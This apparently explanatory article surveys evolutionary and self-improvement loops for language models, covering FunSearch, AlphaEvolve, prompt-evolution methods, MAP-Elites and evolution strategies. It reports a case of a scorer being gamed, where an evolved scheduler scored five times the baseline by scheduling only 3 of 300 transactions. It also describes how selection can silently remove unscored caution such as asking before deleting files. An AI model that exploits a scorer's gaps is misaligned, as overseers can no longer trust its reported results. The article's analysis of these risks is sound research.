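# Evolutionary search and self-improvement loops in language models, and the traits they select for

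## What does it mean to evolve a language model?

Evolving a language model means making several altered versions of it, or of the text and software it works with, scoring each one on a task, and building the next versions from those that scored well. Researchers use such loops to discover algorithms, write better instructions for a model, train the model itself, and improve the agents that run on it. This work is recent and growing fast. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys research on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. Its core collection has fewer than ten papers per quarter from early 2024 and about 500 from the second quarter of 2026.

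A loop like this selects for whatever raises the score. Habits that the score doesn't measure, such as admitting uncertainty or asking before deleting a file, can also change from one generation of models to the next.

### Models, weights, prompts and agents

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. It can write an answer, an essay or a working computer program by repeatedly adding its prediction to the text and predicting again. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine those predictions. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model.

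A prompt is the text a model receives before it starts writing, such as instructions, examples or a question. The same weights can produce very different work from different prompts. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads the state of a task, chooses an action such as editing a file, receives the result, and repeats until a stopping rule ends the loop. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is everything around the model that makes this possible, including its standing instructions, tools, memory and controlling code.

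### The conditions for selection

*The Units of Selection*, by the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), gives the standard statement of what natural selection requires. Individuals in a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance and concluded that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. Resources do not have to be scarce. If two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still comes to make up more of the mixture.

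Genes can meet these conditions, and so can a folder of computer files. Each candidate in a loop is a variant. Variation comes from a language model that rewrites an existing variant, or from random noise in the weights. Heredity comes from copying, since a new variant starts as a copy of its parent and keeps whatever the edit doesn't change. Reproduction depends on the fitness score, the number that determines which variants the loop keeps or builds on. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which describes a system for evolving coding agents, borrows biologists' terms and treats an agent's source code as its genotype and its test results as its phenotype.

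Any of these parts can be weak. Classical genetic algorithms change their candidates at random, but the newer loops prompt a language model for each change. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) notes that such edits have repeatedly been observed to push programs towards particular structures, so a hundred edits may contain few real differences. Model calls also cost money, so many loops keep only dozens or low hundreds of candidates, as *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) points out.

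Heredity can fail in a subtler way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes populations that formally satisfy Lewontin's conditions but do not change, because the parents with the most offspring are not the ones whose offspring resemble them. Something similar happens when a variant scores well by luck on a noisy test. The loop copies the variant, but its descendants do no better than those of other variants.

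In nearly all of these loops, people choose how variants are scored and control the copying, much as Darwin's pigeon breeders chose which birds would mate. Open competition, in which no one controls the selection, is a separate case.

### Four things that can evolve

The phrase "evolving a language model" is loose, because in three of the four common cases the weights never change.

In the best-known case, the variants are programs that a model writes. An evaluator runs and scores each program, and the model then edits the better ones further. Teaching notes from the University of Virginia trace this design through two Google DeepMind systems, FunSearch and its larger successor AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve evolved a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of the computing capacity of Google's data centres. The model supplied the mutations, and the result was ordinary code.

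Prompts and longer written procedures can evolve in the same way, with wording in place of code. The Virginia notes describe EvoSkill, a 2026 system that evolves folders of instructions for an agent to consult, and that raised accuracy on questions about US Treasury documents from 60.6% to 67.9%.

Evolving the weights changes the model itself. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, were the first to successfully evolve all the weights of models with billions of parameters. The remaining case is evolving an agent's own code, and the best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025). Engineers have good reason to work on the scaffold. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) report in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* that when the same model runs in different scaffolds, its typical failures depend more on the scaffold's design than on the model's family.

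### One generation of a toy loop

Suppose a company wants a better standing prompt for an agent that fixes bugs. It tries four prompts on the same 20 bugs, then draws parents from the best half, with chances in proportion to their scores. This rule is adapted from *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), which draws parents from the best fifth of the pool, too small a share when there are only four prompts.

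| Variant | Bugs fixed (of 20) | Chance of becoming a parent, per draw |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 60% |
| B | 8 | 40% |
| C | 6 | 0% |
| D | 4 | 0% |

Two draws happen to pick A and B. A language model receives each parent with its score and writes an altered version. A's child adds an instruction to run the tests before finishing, and fixes 14 bugs. B's child adds a long checklist and fixes 7. The pool now holds six prompts and the loop keeps the best four, so the next generation starts with scores of 14, 12, 8 and 7. The average rises from 7.5 to 10.25. B's child survives despite scoring lower than its parent, because C and D scored even lower.

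The test ignored the fact that C was the only prompt that told the agent to ask before deleting files. This caution is a trait, a lasting feature of a variant's behaviour whether or not anyone scores it, and it disappeared from the population without anyone deciding to remove it. The scores alone can't show whether C scored low because asking took time and so reduced the number of fixes, or for some unrelated reason.

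### Training, sampling and tuning by hand

Most language model training follows a gradient. The training algorithm calculates, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have improved the result, then shifts all the weights a little in the better direction. This changes one model step by step, without competing variants. Evolution needs only a score for each variant as a whole, so it can work on a prompt or a scaffold, where there is no gradient to follow. The score can also span several answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) evolved weights for this reason. Its score depended on how a model's answer to a question matched its separate answer about its own knowledge, and standard gradient training handles those as unrelated inputs.

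The boundary is less sharp for weights than for code. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes evolution strategies, a method that adds different random noise to many copies of a model, scores each copy, and moves the original weights towards the noise that produced high scores. The next generation descends from a weighted blend of all the copies rather than a single winner, and the blend approximates a gradient step.

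Sampling many answers and keeping the best differs from evolution because it has no heredity. Each answer starts from scratch, and the best one isn't used to produce new ones. The two are easy to confuse because both produce many candidates and select by score. Pure sampling relies only on what Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, call width, the number of independent runs from which one keeps the best result. They separate its effect from that of depth, the number of rounds of editing within each run.

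*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports that evolving programs over many steps has less advantage over drawing fresh samples than many published comparisons suggest. An evolutionary step uses about six times as many tokens as a fresh sample, because its prompt must include the parent program and part of the archive of past variants. The team replayed 600 logged runs, gave sampling the same token budget and excluded programs that had exploited the scorer. Evolution won by 5% or less on 12 of 15 pairings of task and method. It won by 23 to 28% on the other three, which all involved the same geometry puzzle, where editing a good solution kept producing better ones. These margins are lower bounds, since sampling had levelled off within the budget while evolution was still improving.

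Other results are mixed. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that in every setting at least one of two simple methods matched or beat a purpose-built evolutionary system, although one of the two also had some heredity because it fed earlier programs back to the model. But *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that those simple methods do not consistently surpass the leading systems, and found them worse on the three domains it examined. In *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026), one unbroken evolutionary run of 200 programs did 1.15 times as well as 200 independent samples on one of two tasks. The value of inheritance seems to depend heavily on the task. This also matters for traits, because a tendency can build up over generations only where variants inherit something.

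A person who tunes an agent by hand also makes changes, tests them and keeps some. Shah and Kathrotia treat manual tuning as the first generation of scaffold engineering, and cite audits of dozens of releases in which it often stalled or broke things that used to work. People are slow and try few variants, but someone who reads the failed runs can reject a change that made the agent reckless, even if it raised the score. An automatic loop can do this only if its designers built in a check.

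### Many variants or a single line

In a self-improvement loop, a system repeatedly helps produce changes to itself and keeps those judged better. Some of these loops are evolutionary in the sense used here, because they select among several variants. Many have a single line of descent, with one current version, one proposed patch, and a check that decides whether the patch stays. Shah and Kathrotia find that this approach uses fewer resources and is easier to audit, but tends to get stuck when an early design choice limits everything after it. Systems that keep an archive can branch from an older variant.

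A single line still involves selection, since each patch competes with the version it would replace. Selection disappears only when every new version is accepted. *Hyperagents* (2026) came close to that in one comparison run, which removed the archive and had each new agent replace its predecessor. Whether a system keeps a single line or an archive also affects unscored traits. If a single line loses its caution, only a later edit can restore it, whereas an archive may still hold a cautious ancestor.

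### The score and the trait

The fitness score is usually a result on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. This is mostly because a loop may have to score thousands of variants, and human judges are slow and expensive. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, surveyed 45 self-improvement systems and found that 69% relied on a target a machine can check, such as a test suite, an answer key or a number to maximise. Chen and colleagues add that demonstrated gains tend to be strongest where the check is most reliable, with formal verifiers the most reliable and a model's opinion of its own work the least.

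A benchmark result is evidence about a capability, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers often report the two as if they were the same. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the concept to language models.

In one task from the token study, programs had to schedule 300 database transactions so that they finished quickly. The best program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three of them. The scorer checked that the schedule was valid for the transactions it contained, but not that it contained all 300. Once Oved and colleagues required complete schedules, the fivefold advantage shrank to 2%.

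### From proof to test

The idea of machines that improve machines is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and declined to guess what principles the later machines would follow. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later applied the term "recursive self-improvement" to this kind of growth, which requires a system to get better at improving, not just at a task.

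Good gave no procedure, but the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) supplied one, at least in theory, in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which measures how well things are going and are expected to go. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code and a proof that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. The machine changes itself only after finding such a proof, and the rewrite may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding something better later, so a proved rewrite is the best available choice, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

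The drawback is that a Gödel machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that every consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, using the self-referential formulas that inspired Schmidhuber's design. Other proofs exist but would take too long to find. In practical AI systems, even ordinary changes can be impossible to prove beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for a coding agent, which might help or might confuse the model, and no one can prove in advance which it will do.

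Today's loops therefore make a change and test it instead of proving that it helps. A proof would have covered everything in the utility function over the machine's whole expected future, while a benchmark covers only the tasks it contains. Even a Gödel machine would have had no reason to preserve a trait that its utility function left out, so the problem of unscored traits did not begin with testing. Testing also adds an inference from scores to ability. Zhang and colleagues say their method assumes that a higher benchmark score means better coding, and that better coding means a better ability to self-modify.

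## How does a language model drive a search over programs and prompts?

Computer scientists were evolving programs long before language models existed, in a field called genetic programming. Mutation was the hard part because a random change to a line of code usually breaks it. Researchers therefore wrote a list of allowed changes by hand for each problem, and they needed some idea of what the solution would look like to write a good list. A language model makes the list unnecessary. It was trained on huge amounts of human code, so when prompted with a working program and its score, it can usually write an altered version that still runs.

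The altered version is often no better than its parent, but the evaluator discards the failures, so the model only occasionally needs to produce a good idea.

### FunSearch and its islands

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for functions. It used this arrangement to improve on published results in mathematics. One of its problems is to find the largest cap set, a collection of points with no three in a line, in a grid where every coordinate has three possible values. A person writes most of the program, which starts with no points and repeatedly adds whichever allowed point has the highest priority. Only the function that assigns priorities evolves, and it starts by giving every point the same priority.

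For each new version of a function, FunSearch puts two earlier versions in a prompt, the lower-scoring one first. Their names end in v0 and v1. The prompt then gives the header of an empty function whose name ends in v2, and the model fills it in. Using two earlier versions gave better results than using one, and adding more helped little.

If a search always breeds from the best programs, the population fills with near-copies of one design. The search then stalls if no small edit improves that design, even when a very different program would do better. FunSearch guards against this by evolving separate groups of programs, called islands, independently. Every four hours it clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with a copy of the best program from a surviving island.

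Within an island, FunSearch groups programs by their scores on each input, so programs with the same average score go into different groups if they do well on different inputs. It favours high-scoring groups, and shorter programs within each group. This preference for brevity is a second criterion, separate from the score, and it helped keep the winning code readable. The team noticed that one program treated certain coordinates interchangeably, and they restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry. This raised the best lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets from 2.2180 to 2.2202. FunSearch had reached 2.2184 without the restriction.

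The experiments used about a million samples from the model. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any previously known, but in only 4 of 140 runs. It also evolved a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. On the largest test, with 100,000 items, the rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% more for the standard "best fit" rule.

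### AlphaEvolve, step by step

FunSearch could evolve one function of 10 to 20 lines. Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), evolves whole files of up to several hundred lines. It uses stronger models and needs only thousands of samples.

To start a run, a person puts special comments around the parts of a program that may change and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. The rest of the program stays fixed. The starting code has to run, but it can be trivial.

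From there the loop runs without human input. It draws a parent program, and a few others as inspiration, from its database of past programs and assembles a prompt. In one example, the task is to improve an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier program that classified 79.6% of images correctly, the current one at 86.2%, and a request for a new idea. The model's reply contains a rationale, that a larger network with some protection against overfitting should do better, followed by a list of edits. Each edit pairs an exact piece of the old code with the text to replace it. The loop applies the edits to produce a child program.

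The loop then tests each child program in stages of increasing difficulty. A child that fails the quick, small tests never reaches the later ones, which can take around 100 hours of computing per program. A separate model call can grade qualities that are hard to write into an evaluation function, such as simplicity. The loop can either count this grade as a further score or reject programs that fall short. Without such a check, a program that exploits a gap in the evaluation function survives as easily as one that solves the task.

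The loop then stores the promising programs with their scores and outputs, and draws the next parent. Two models write the programs, a fast one that supplies many ideas and a slower one that supplies fewer but better ones. The instructions in the prompt can also evolve, in a separate database.

### MAP-Elites on a small grid

AlphaEvolve's rule for storing and drawing programs combines ideas from islands and from an older algorithm, MAP-Elites. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, designed MAP-Elites to find the best solution of each kind instead of the best overall. The user picks a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides each into ranges to make a grid. Each cell holds the best solution found so far with those features. The algorithm picks a stored solution at random, makes an altered copy, and measures the copy's features and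 score. The copy takes the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring solution. Otherwise the algorithm discards the copy.

The four bug-fixing prompts from the toy loop, A to D, fixed 12, 8, 6 and 4 of 20 bugs. Suppose we sort them into cells by length and by whether they tell the agent to ask before deleting files. A and C are both short, but only one has that instruction, so each gets its own cell. B and D are both long and lack the instruction, so they fall in the same cell, and B keeps it because it fixed more bugs. The fourth cell, for long prompts with the instruction, stays empty.

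Every occupied cell has the same chance of supplying a parent, so C is as likely as A to have a child. Suppose the draws are A, B, C and C again. A's child fixes 14 bugs and replaces A. B's child fixes 7, one fewer than B, and is discarded. C's first child, a longer prompt that still asks, fixes only 5 bugs but fills the empty cell. C's second child adds an instruction to run the tests, fixes 9 bugs and replaces C.

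| | Does not ask before deleting | Asks before deleting |
|---|---|---|
| **Short prompt** | A's child, 14 | C's second child, 9 |
| **Long prompt** | B, 8 | C's first child, 5 |

These four prompts average 9 bugs, below the 10.25 of the toy loop's survivors, and the algorithm has discarded A, the second-best prompt so far. But it has kept two cautious prompts, one of which is improving, while the toy loop lost that trait. Mouret and Clune report that such a grid often also produces a better overall winner, because a good solution in one cell may descend from a mediocre one in another. However, the grid preserves only the features that someone chose as axes. If length had been the only axis, C would have lost its place to A at the start.

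### What AlphaEvolve has found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4×4 grids of numbers in the obvious way takes 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for such methods, and after 15 mutations the program found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Saving one multiplication matters because the method can be applied repeatedly to the blocks of larger matrices. Some earlier methods also needed fewer than 49, but they either could not be applied repeatedly or worked only in arithmetic with two values.

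Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. For many of the problems, the variants were again search programs. Each received the best construction so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. The traits that scored well therefore changed during a run. The best early programs made large gains from poor starting points, and later ones specialised in fine adjustments.

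AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres is a few lines of arithmetic, and it recovers 0.7% of their capacity. The team evolved the rule in a simulator, checked it on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then deployed it. They chose it over a neural network partly because engineers can read and debug the code. AlphaEvolve also used edits from earlier Gemini models to speed up a core routine for training Gemini, Google's language model, by 23% on average, which cut total training time by 1%.

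Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company was regularly using the system to design its next AI chips. AlphaEvolve had also improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which cut mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%. On a power-grid planning problem, it raised the share of cases in which a neural network finds a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. Among commercial users, Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and FM Logistic improved its routing by 10.4%. These figures compare AlphaEvolve's solutions with earlier ones, so they don't show how well a simpler search would have done.

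### Evolving prompts

Almost any prompt will run, but randomly swapping its words soon produces nonsense. *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a language model to carry out the steps of two standard evolutionary algorithms on whole sentences. In the genetic version, the loop selects two parent prompts with probability proportional to their scores, and the model merges them and alters the result. A population of ten prompts produces ten children, and the best ten of the twenty survive.

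The other version follows an algorithm called differential evolution. The model finds the parts where two random prompts differ and alters only those, on the assumption that whatever two surviving prompts share is probably useful. It combines the altered parts with the best prompt so far, then mixes the result with one existing prompt. The new prompt replaces the existing one only if it scores higher.

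On seven text-classification tasks with a small model, Alpaca-7B, the genetic version averaged 76.25% and the differential version 77.05%, compared with 71.07% for hand-written instructions. APE, an older method that relies mainly on resampling prompts, averaged 73.80% from a starting population of the same size. Nearly half of the differential version's lead over APE came from a single task, classifying sentences as subjective or objective.

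*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) also evolves the editing instructions. Each unit in its population contains two task prompts, which the model uses one after the other, and a mutation prompt, which is the instruction for rewriting them. One mutation prompt, for example, is to restate the instruction in entirely different words. The model also rewrites the mutation prompt, following a separate, fixed instruction to improve it. The loop pairs its 50 units at random, scores them on batches of 100 training questions, and overwrites the loser of each pair with an altered copy of the winner.

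Selection acts on mutation prompts only indirectly. A new mutation prompt is immediately used to rewrite the task prompt in the same unit, and if the rewritten task prompt scores well, both spread together. An unhelpful mutation prompt can also spread if it shares a unit with a good task prompt. Still, the self-editing parts seem to help, since removing any of them made results worse in nearly all of the team's tests.

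Promptbreeder scored 83.9% on a set of school maths problems, compared with 80.2% for OPRO, a method with a fixed editing instruction. Promptbreeder's winning prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION". For detecting hate speech, Promptbreeder evolved two long prompts that scored 89%, compared with 80% for a one-line instruction.

When Fernando and colleagues gave a language model a list of existing prompts with their scores, it mostly returned copies of entries, so they removed the scores. Two years later, AlphaEvolve's prompts routinely included scores.

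Even when a model can use a score, the score shows only that a prompt failed, not why. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by running a prompt on a few examples and giving a language model the full record, including the reasoning, any tool calls, and text from the scorer such as error messages. The model identifies what went wrong and writes a revised prompt. If the revision does better on the same examples, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool.

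GEPA chooses parent prompts by their scores on individual validation examples. A prompt is eligible if it has the top score on at least one example, unless another prompt scores at least as well on every example and better on at least one. Eligible prompts that have the top score on more examples are more likely to be chosen.

Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with two others, keeping the rest of the system fixed. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, an open model, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 for always editing the best prompt and 5.11 for keeping the best four. Always editing the best prompt also lowered the model's score on following precise instructions, from 36.90% before the search to 30.44%.

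The GEPA paper also compares its method with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a model's weights by trial and error. Over six tasks, GEPA gained 9.62 points and GRPO 3.68, although GEPA used about 3,900 trial runs per task and GRPO 24,000. GRPO did better on competition maths. On the task that rewarded protecting private information, GEPA's score rose from 80.8 to 91.9.

The same loop can make a model worse if someone reverses the score. In a separate experiment that rewarded lower accuracy, GEPA found a prompt that cut another model's accuracy on competition maths from 76% to 10%. The prompt contained irrelevant trivia about honey, rivers and dolphins.

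### What survives besides the top score

The selection rules in these systems differ mainly in which lower-scoring variants they keep. This can determine whether a trait that the score doesn't measure survives. The table shows what each rule would do with the toy loop's cautious prompt C, which fixed 6 bugs.

| Selection rule | System | How long C lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the best N | EvoPrompt, genetic version | Until the first cut, when four others score higher |
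| Replace a prompt only with its own better child | EvoPrompt, differential version | Until a child of C fixes more than 6 bugs |
| Overwrite the loser of each random pair | Promptbreeder | Past the first round only if it meets D, a one-in-three chance |
| Empty the worst half of the islands | FunSearch | Until its island is in the worst half at a reset |
| Keep prompts that lead on some example | GEPA | As long as it fixes a bug that no other prompt fixes |
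| Keep the best in each cell | MAP-Elites | Until a better prompt takes its cell |

Only MAP-Elites can protect C's caution directly, and only if someone makes caution an axis of the grid. Any prompt that replaces C in its cell must then also make the model ask before deleting. Under the other rules, C survives because of its score, its unusual strengths or luck, and its caution survives only because it is part of C.

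### Evolving the answers

*Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies similar operations to partly finished answers. Each variant is a sequence of reasoning steps or actions. Most search methods can only extend such a sequence, but bidirectional evolutionary search can also merge two sequences, delete a weak step, transplant a step from one into another, or join the start of one to the end of another. A model does the merging where literal cutting would make no sense, as with programs.

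That is the forward half of the search; in the backward half, the model splits the problem into sub-goals and attaches a check to each. A variant's score is a weighted average of its scores on the whole problem and on the sub-goals. With equal weights, an answer that fails overall but meets one of two sub-goals scores 0.25 instead of zero. The loop also scores pairs of parents by the sub-goals they meet between them, so two weak answers that meet different sub-goals can score higher as a pair than two better answers that meet the same ones.

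Xu and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for recombination. Under certain assumptions, nearly every long answer that a model samples falls within a narrow band of probability. Combining parts of separate answers can produce one outside that band, which the model would almost never write in a single attempt. The argument doesn't show that such answers are correct, so the search depends on the checks. When the team removed the sub-goals on a set of logic puzzles, the results were similar to or worse than those of a standard training method without the search.

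They then added the method to ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. One test was to pack circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. With the same model and budget, the combination averaged 2.623 over three runs, compared with 2.478 for ShinkaEvolve alone and 2.537 for GEPA.

The method can also supply training data. On questions that require facts from several documents, training on the answers it found raised a small model's accuracy from 4.0% to 9.1%. Plain GRPO lowered accuracy to 2.1%, because 93% of its groups of attempts contained no success to learn from. The GRPO-trained model also looked things up about half as often as before. The search took 4.8 times as long per training step.

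### Does evolution earn its cost?

Simple methods can often match evolutionary search. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* compared two of them with ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system with dozens of settings to tune, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Each method had $20 of model calls per problem. The first simple method was independent sampling. In the second, the model wrote a batch of programs, was shown a random selection of those that ran, and wrote another batch. This method used scores only to pick the final winner.

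Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the batch method did so on six. Both methods took 1 to 3 hours per problem, compared with about 10 for ShinkaEvolve. The team had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so chance may explain some of these results. But on ten optimisation problems from programming contests, where each method wrote 50 programs, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

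This also weakens one of the results for bidirectional search. Its best run on the circle-packing problem reached 2.632, the same figure that independent sampling reached in the $20 test. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because the models and budgets differed. Still, Xu and colleagues did not include independent sampling in their circle-packing test, and it might have done well.

A problem's setup can matter more than the search method. On one problem, where lower is better, every method improved the published bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Rewriting the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions allowed every method to reach 0.3482. Hints in the prompt have a similar effect. ShinkaEvolve matched its own published circle-packing result in three out of three runs with expert hints, but in only one of three without them. A comparison in which one system has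 better hints may therefore mostly measure the effect of the hints.

Noisy scores can undo the benefit of selection. In another experiment, the methods searched for scaffolds that would help a small model with competition maths. All the scaffolds they selected lost more than 10% in accuracy from the validation questions to the test questions. One hand-made scaffold asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. It lost only about 5% and beat all the selected scaffolds on the test. The searches had mostly picked scaffolds that scored well by chance. Retesting the most promising candidates more thoroughly let even independent sampling find a scaffold about as good as taking the most common of ten answers.

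Some evidence that evolution helps comes from ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time. Novikov and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve without evolution, giving the model the same starting program every time. They tested this version on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one. The full system did clearly better on both with the same amount of compute. On matrix multiplication, results also got worse when they used only a small model, removed background information from the prompt, stopped the prompt's instructions from evolving, or let only one function change.

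The two sets of results are compatible because Novikov and colleagues removed inheritance altogether, whereas the batch method keeps it and removes only selection by score. Together they suggest that building on earlier programs often helps, while an elaborate rule for choosing parents may add little. Consistent with this, the batch method matched or beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, on six of ten competitions, while independent sampling did so on two.

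On the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. With a budget of $20 each, both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, so we can't credit the gap to evolution alone.

The best evidence that parent selection matters comes from GEPA, where changing only the selection rule doubled the gain. That experiment covered four prompt tasks and one model, and the comparisons on programs did not produce a similar result.

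## How are a model's weights evolved or retrained on its own output?

Researchers change a model's weights by adding random noise and seeing what helps, by mixing the weights of several existing models, or by having a model write practice material and training it on the parts that pass a check. A model can't edit its own weights the way it edits the text of a prompt or program, because nobody can look at billions of numbers and tell which ones to change.

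### One step of an evolution strategy

An evolution strategy scores noisy copies of one model and moves its weights towards the noise that did well. In the version that Qiu and colleagues applied to language models, the update is:

new θ = θ + α × (1/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N)

- θ is the list of all the model's weights.
- N is the number of copies, or population size.
- εₙ is the noise for copy n. It contains one random number per weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
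- Zₙ is the standardised score of copy n: its score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.
- α is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move.

A further number, the noise scale σ, determines how different the copies are. Copy n has the weights θ + σεₙ.

Suppose a model has only two weights, 2.00 and 1.00, with σ = 0.1 and α = 0.05. One step with three copies might go like this:

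| Copy | Noise (ε) | Weights tested | Tasks solved | Standardised score (Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0, −0.5 | 2.10, 0.95 | 60% | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.3, 1.2 | 2.03, 1.12 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | −0.8, 0.4 | 1.92, 1.04 | 40% | −1.22 |

For the first weight, the sum in brackets is 1.22 × 1.0 + 0 × 0.3 + (−1.22) × (−0.8), or about 2.20. Dividing by 3 and multiplying by 0.05 gives a change of +0.037. The same calculation for the second weight gives −0.018. The new model's weights are 2.037 and 0.982, and the loop discards all three copies.

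Copy 3 influenced the result as much as copy 1 did, because its low score pushed the weights away from its noise. But with so few copies, the second weight may have changed by accident. Perhaps the first weight caused the whole difference in scores, and the second just happened to be lower in the best copy. If the second weight also affected how often the model asks before deleting files, that habit would then have changed even though it had no effect on the score.

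### Results on billion-parameter models

Qiu and colleagues used only 30 copies per step, while earlier work had used 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million weights. To save memory, Qiu and colleagues' program stores the random seed for each copy and regenerates the noise when needed.

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Across seven models, evolution strategies raised average accuracy by 36.4 percentage points. GRPO, the common reinforcement learning method, raised it by about 21 points, and PPO, an older method, by 17.9. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, went from 0.1% to 14.4% with evolution strategies, but never got above 0.5% with reinforcement learning.

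Later comparisons are less favourable to evolution strategies. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, tested two small models on four tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight cases, usually by about 4 points or less. On Countdown with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO reached 14.8% in the first study and 56.4% in the second. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in the GRPO software, settings or evaluation may explain the difference. The first study's margin therefore probably overstates the advantage of evolution strategies, although they appear competitive.

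Larger models don't seem to need larger populations. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, trained models of three sizes with populations of 8 to 64 copies. For the two larger models, 16 copies did almost as well as 64, but the smallest needed 32. They attribute this to larger models having more small sets of weights that can improve performance on a task, which makes random noise more likely to produce a helpful change.

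### EGGROLL's cheaper noise

Running many noisy copies of a model is slow because each has its own weights. Graphics processors work fastest when many inputs share the same weights, since moving numbers in and out of memory takes longer than multiplying them. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) presents EGGROLL, a method that avoids this slowdown by giving the noise a simple structure.

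Each layer of a model stores most of its weights in a grid, or matrix. Drawing separate noise for every weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes nearly 17 million random numbers per copy. EGGROLL can instead draw two lists of 4,096 random numbers, a and b, for a total of 8,192, and set the noise in row i and column j to aᵢ × bⱼ. The general formula is E = (1/√r) × ABᵀ, where A and B each contain r such lists and 1/√r keeps the size of the noise constant as r changes. Setting r to 1 works well in practice.

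All the copies then share the large multiplication by the original weights, and each adds its own small correction. This makes training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations, reaching up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training. Although each copy's noise has a simple pattern, the combined update adds up thousands of different patterns, so it can still change the grid of weights in any direction.

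With the same hardware and time, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 35% on Countdown when trained with EGGROLL, compared with 23% with GRPO. EGGROLL was also used to train a 14-billion-parameter model for 12 hours on 32 processors, where GRPO would have needed too much memory. That model's accuracy rose from 7% to 33% on the 2025 questions of AIME, an American maths competition, but only from 11% to 13% on a harder contest.

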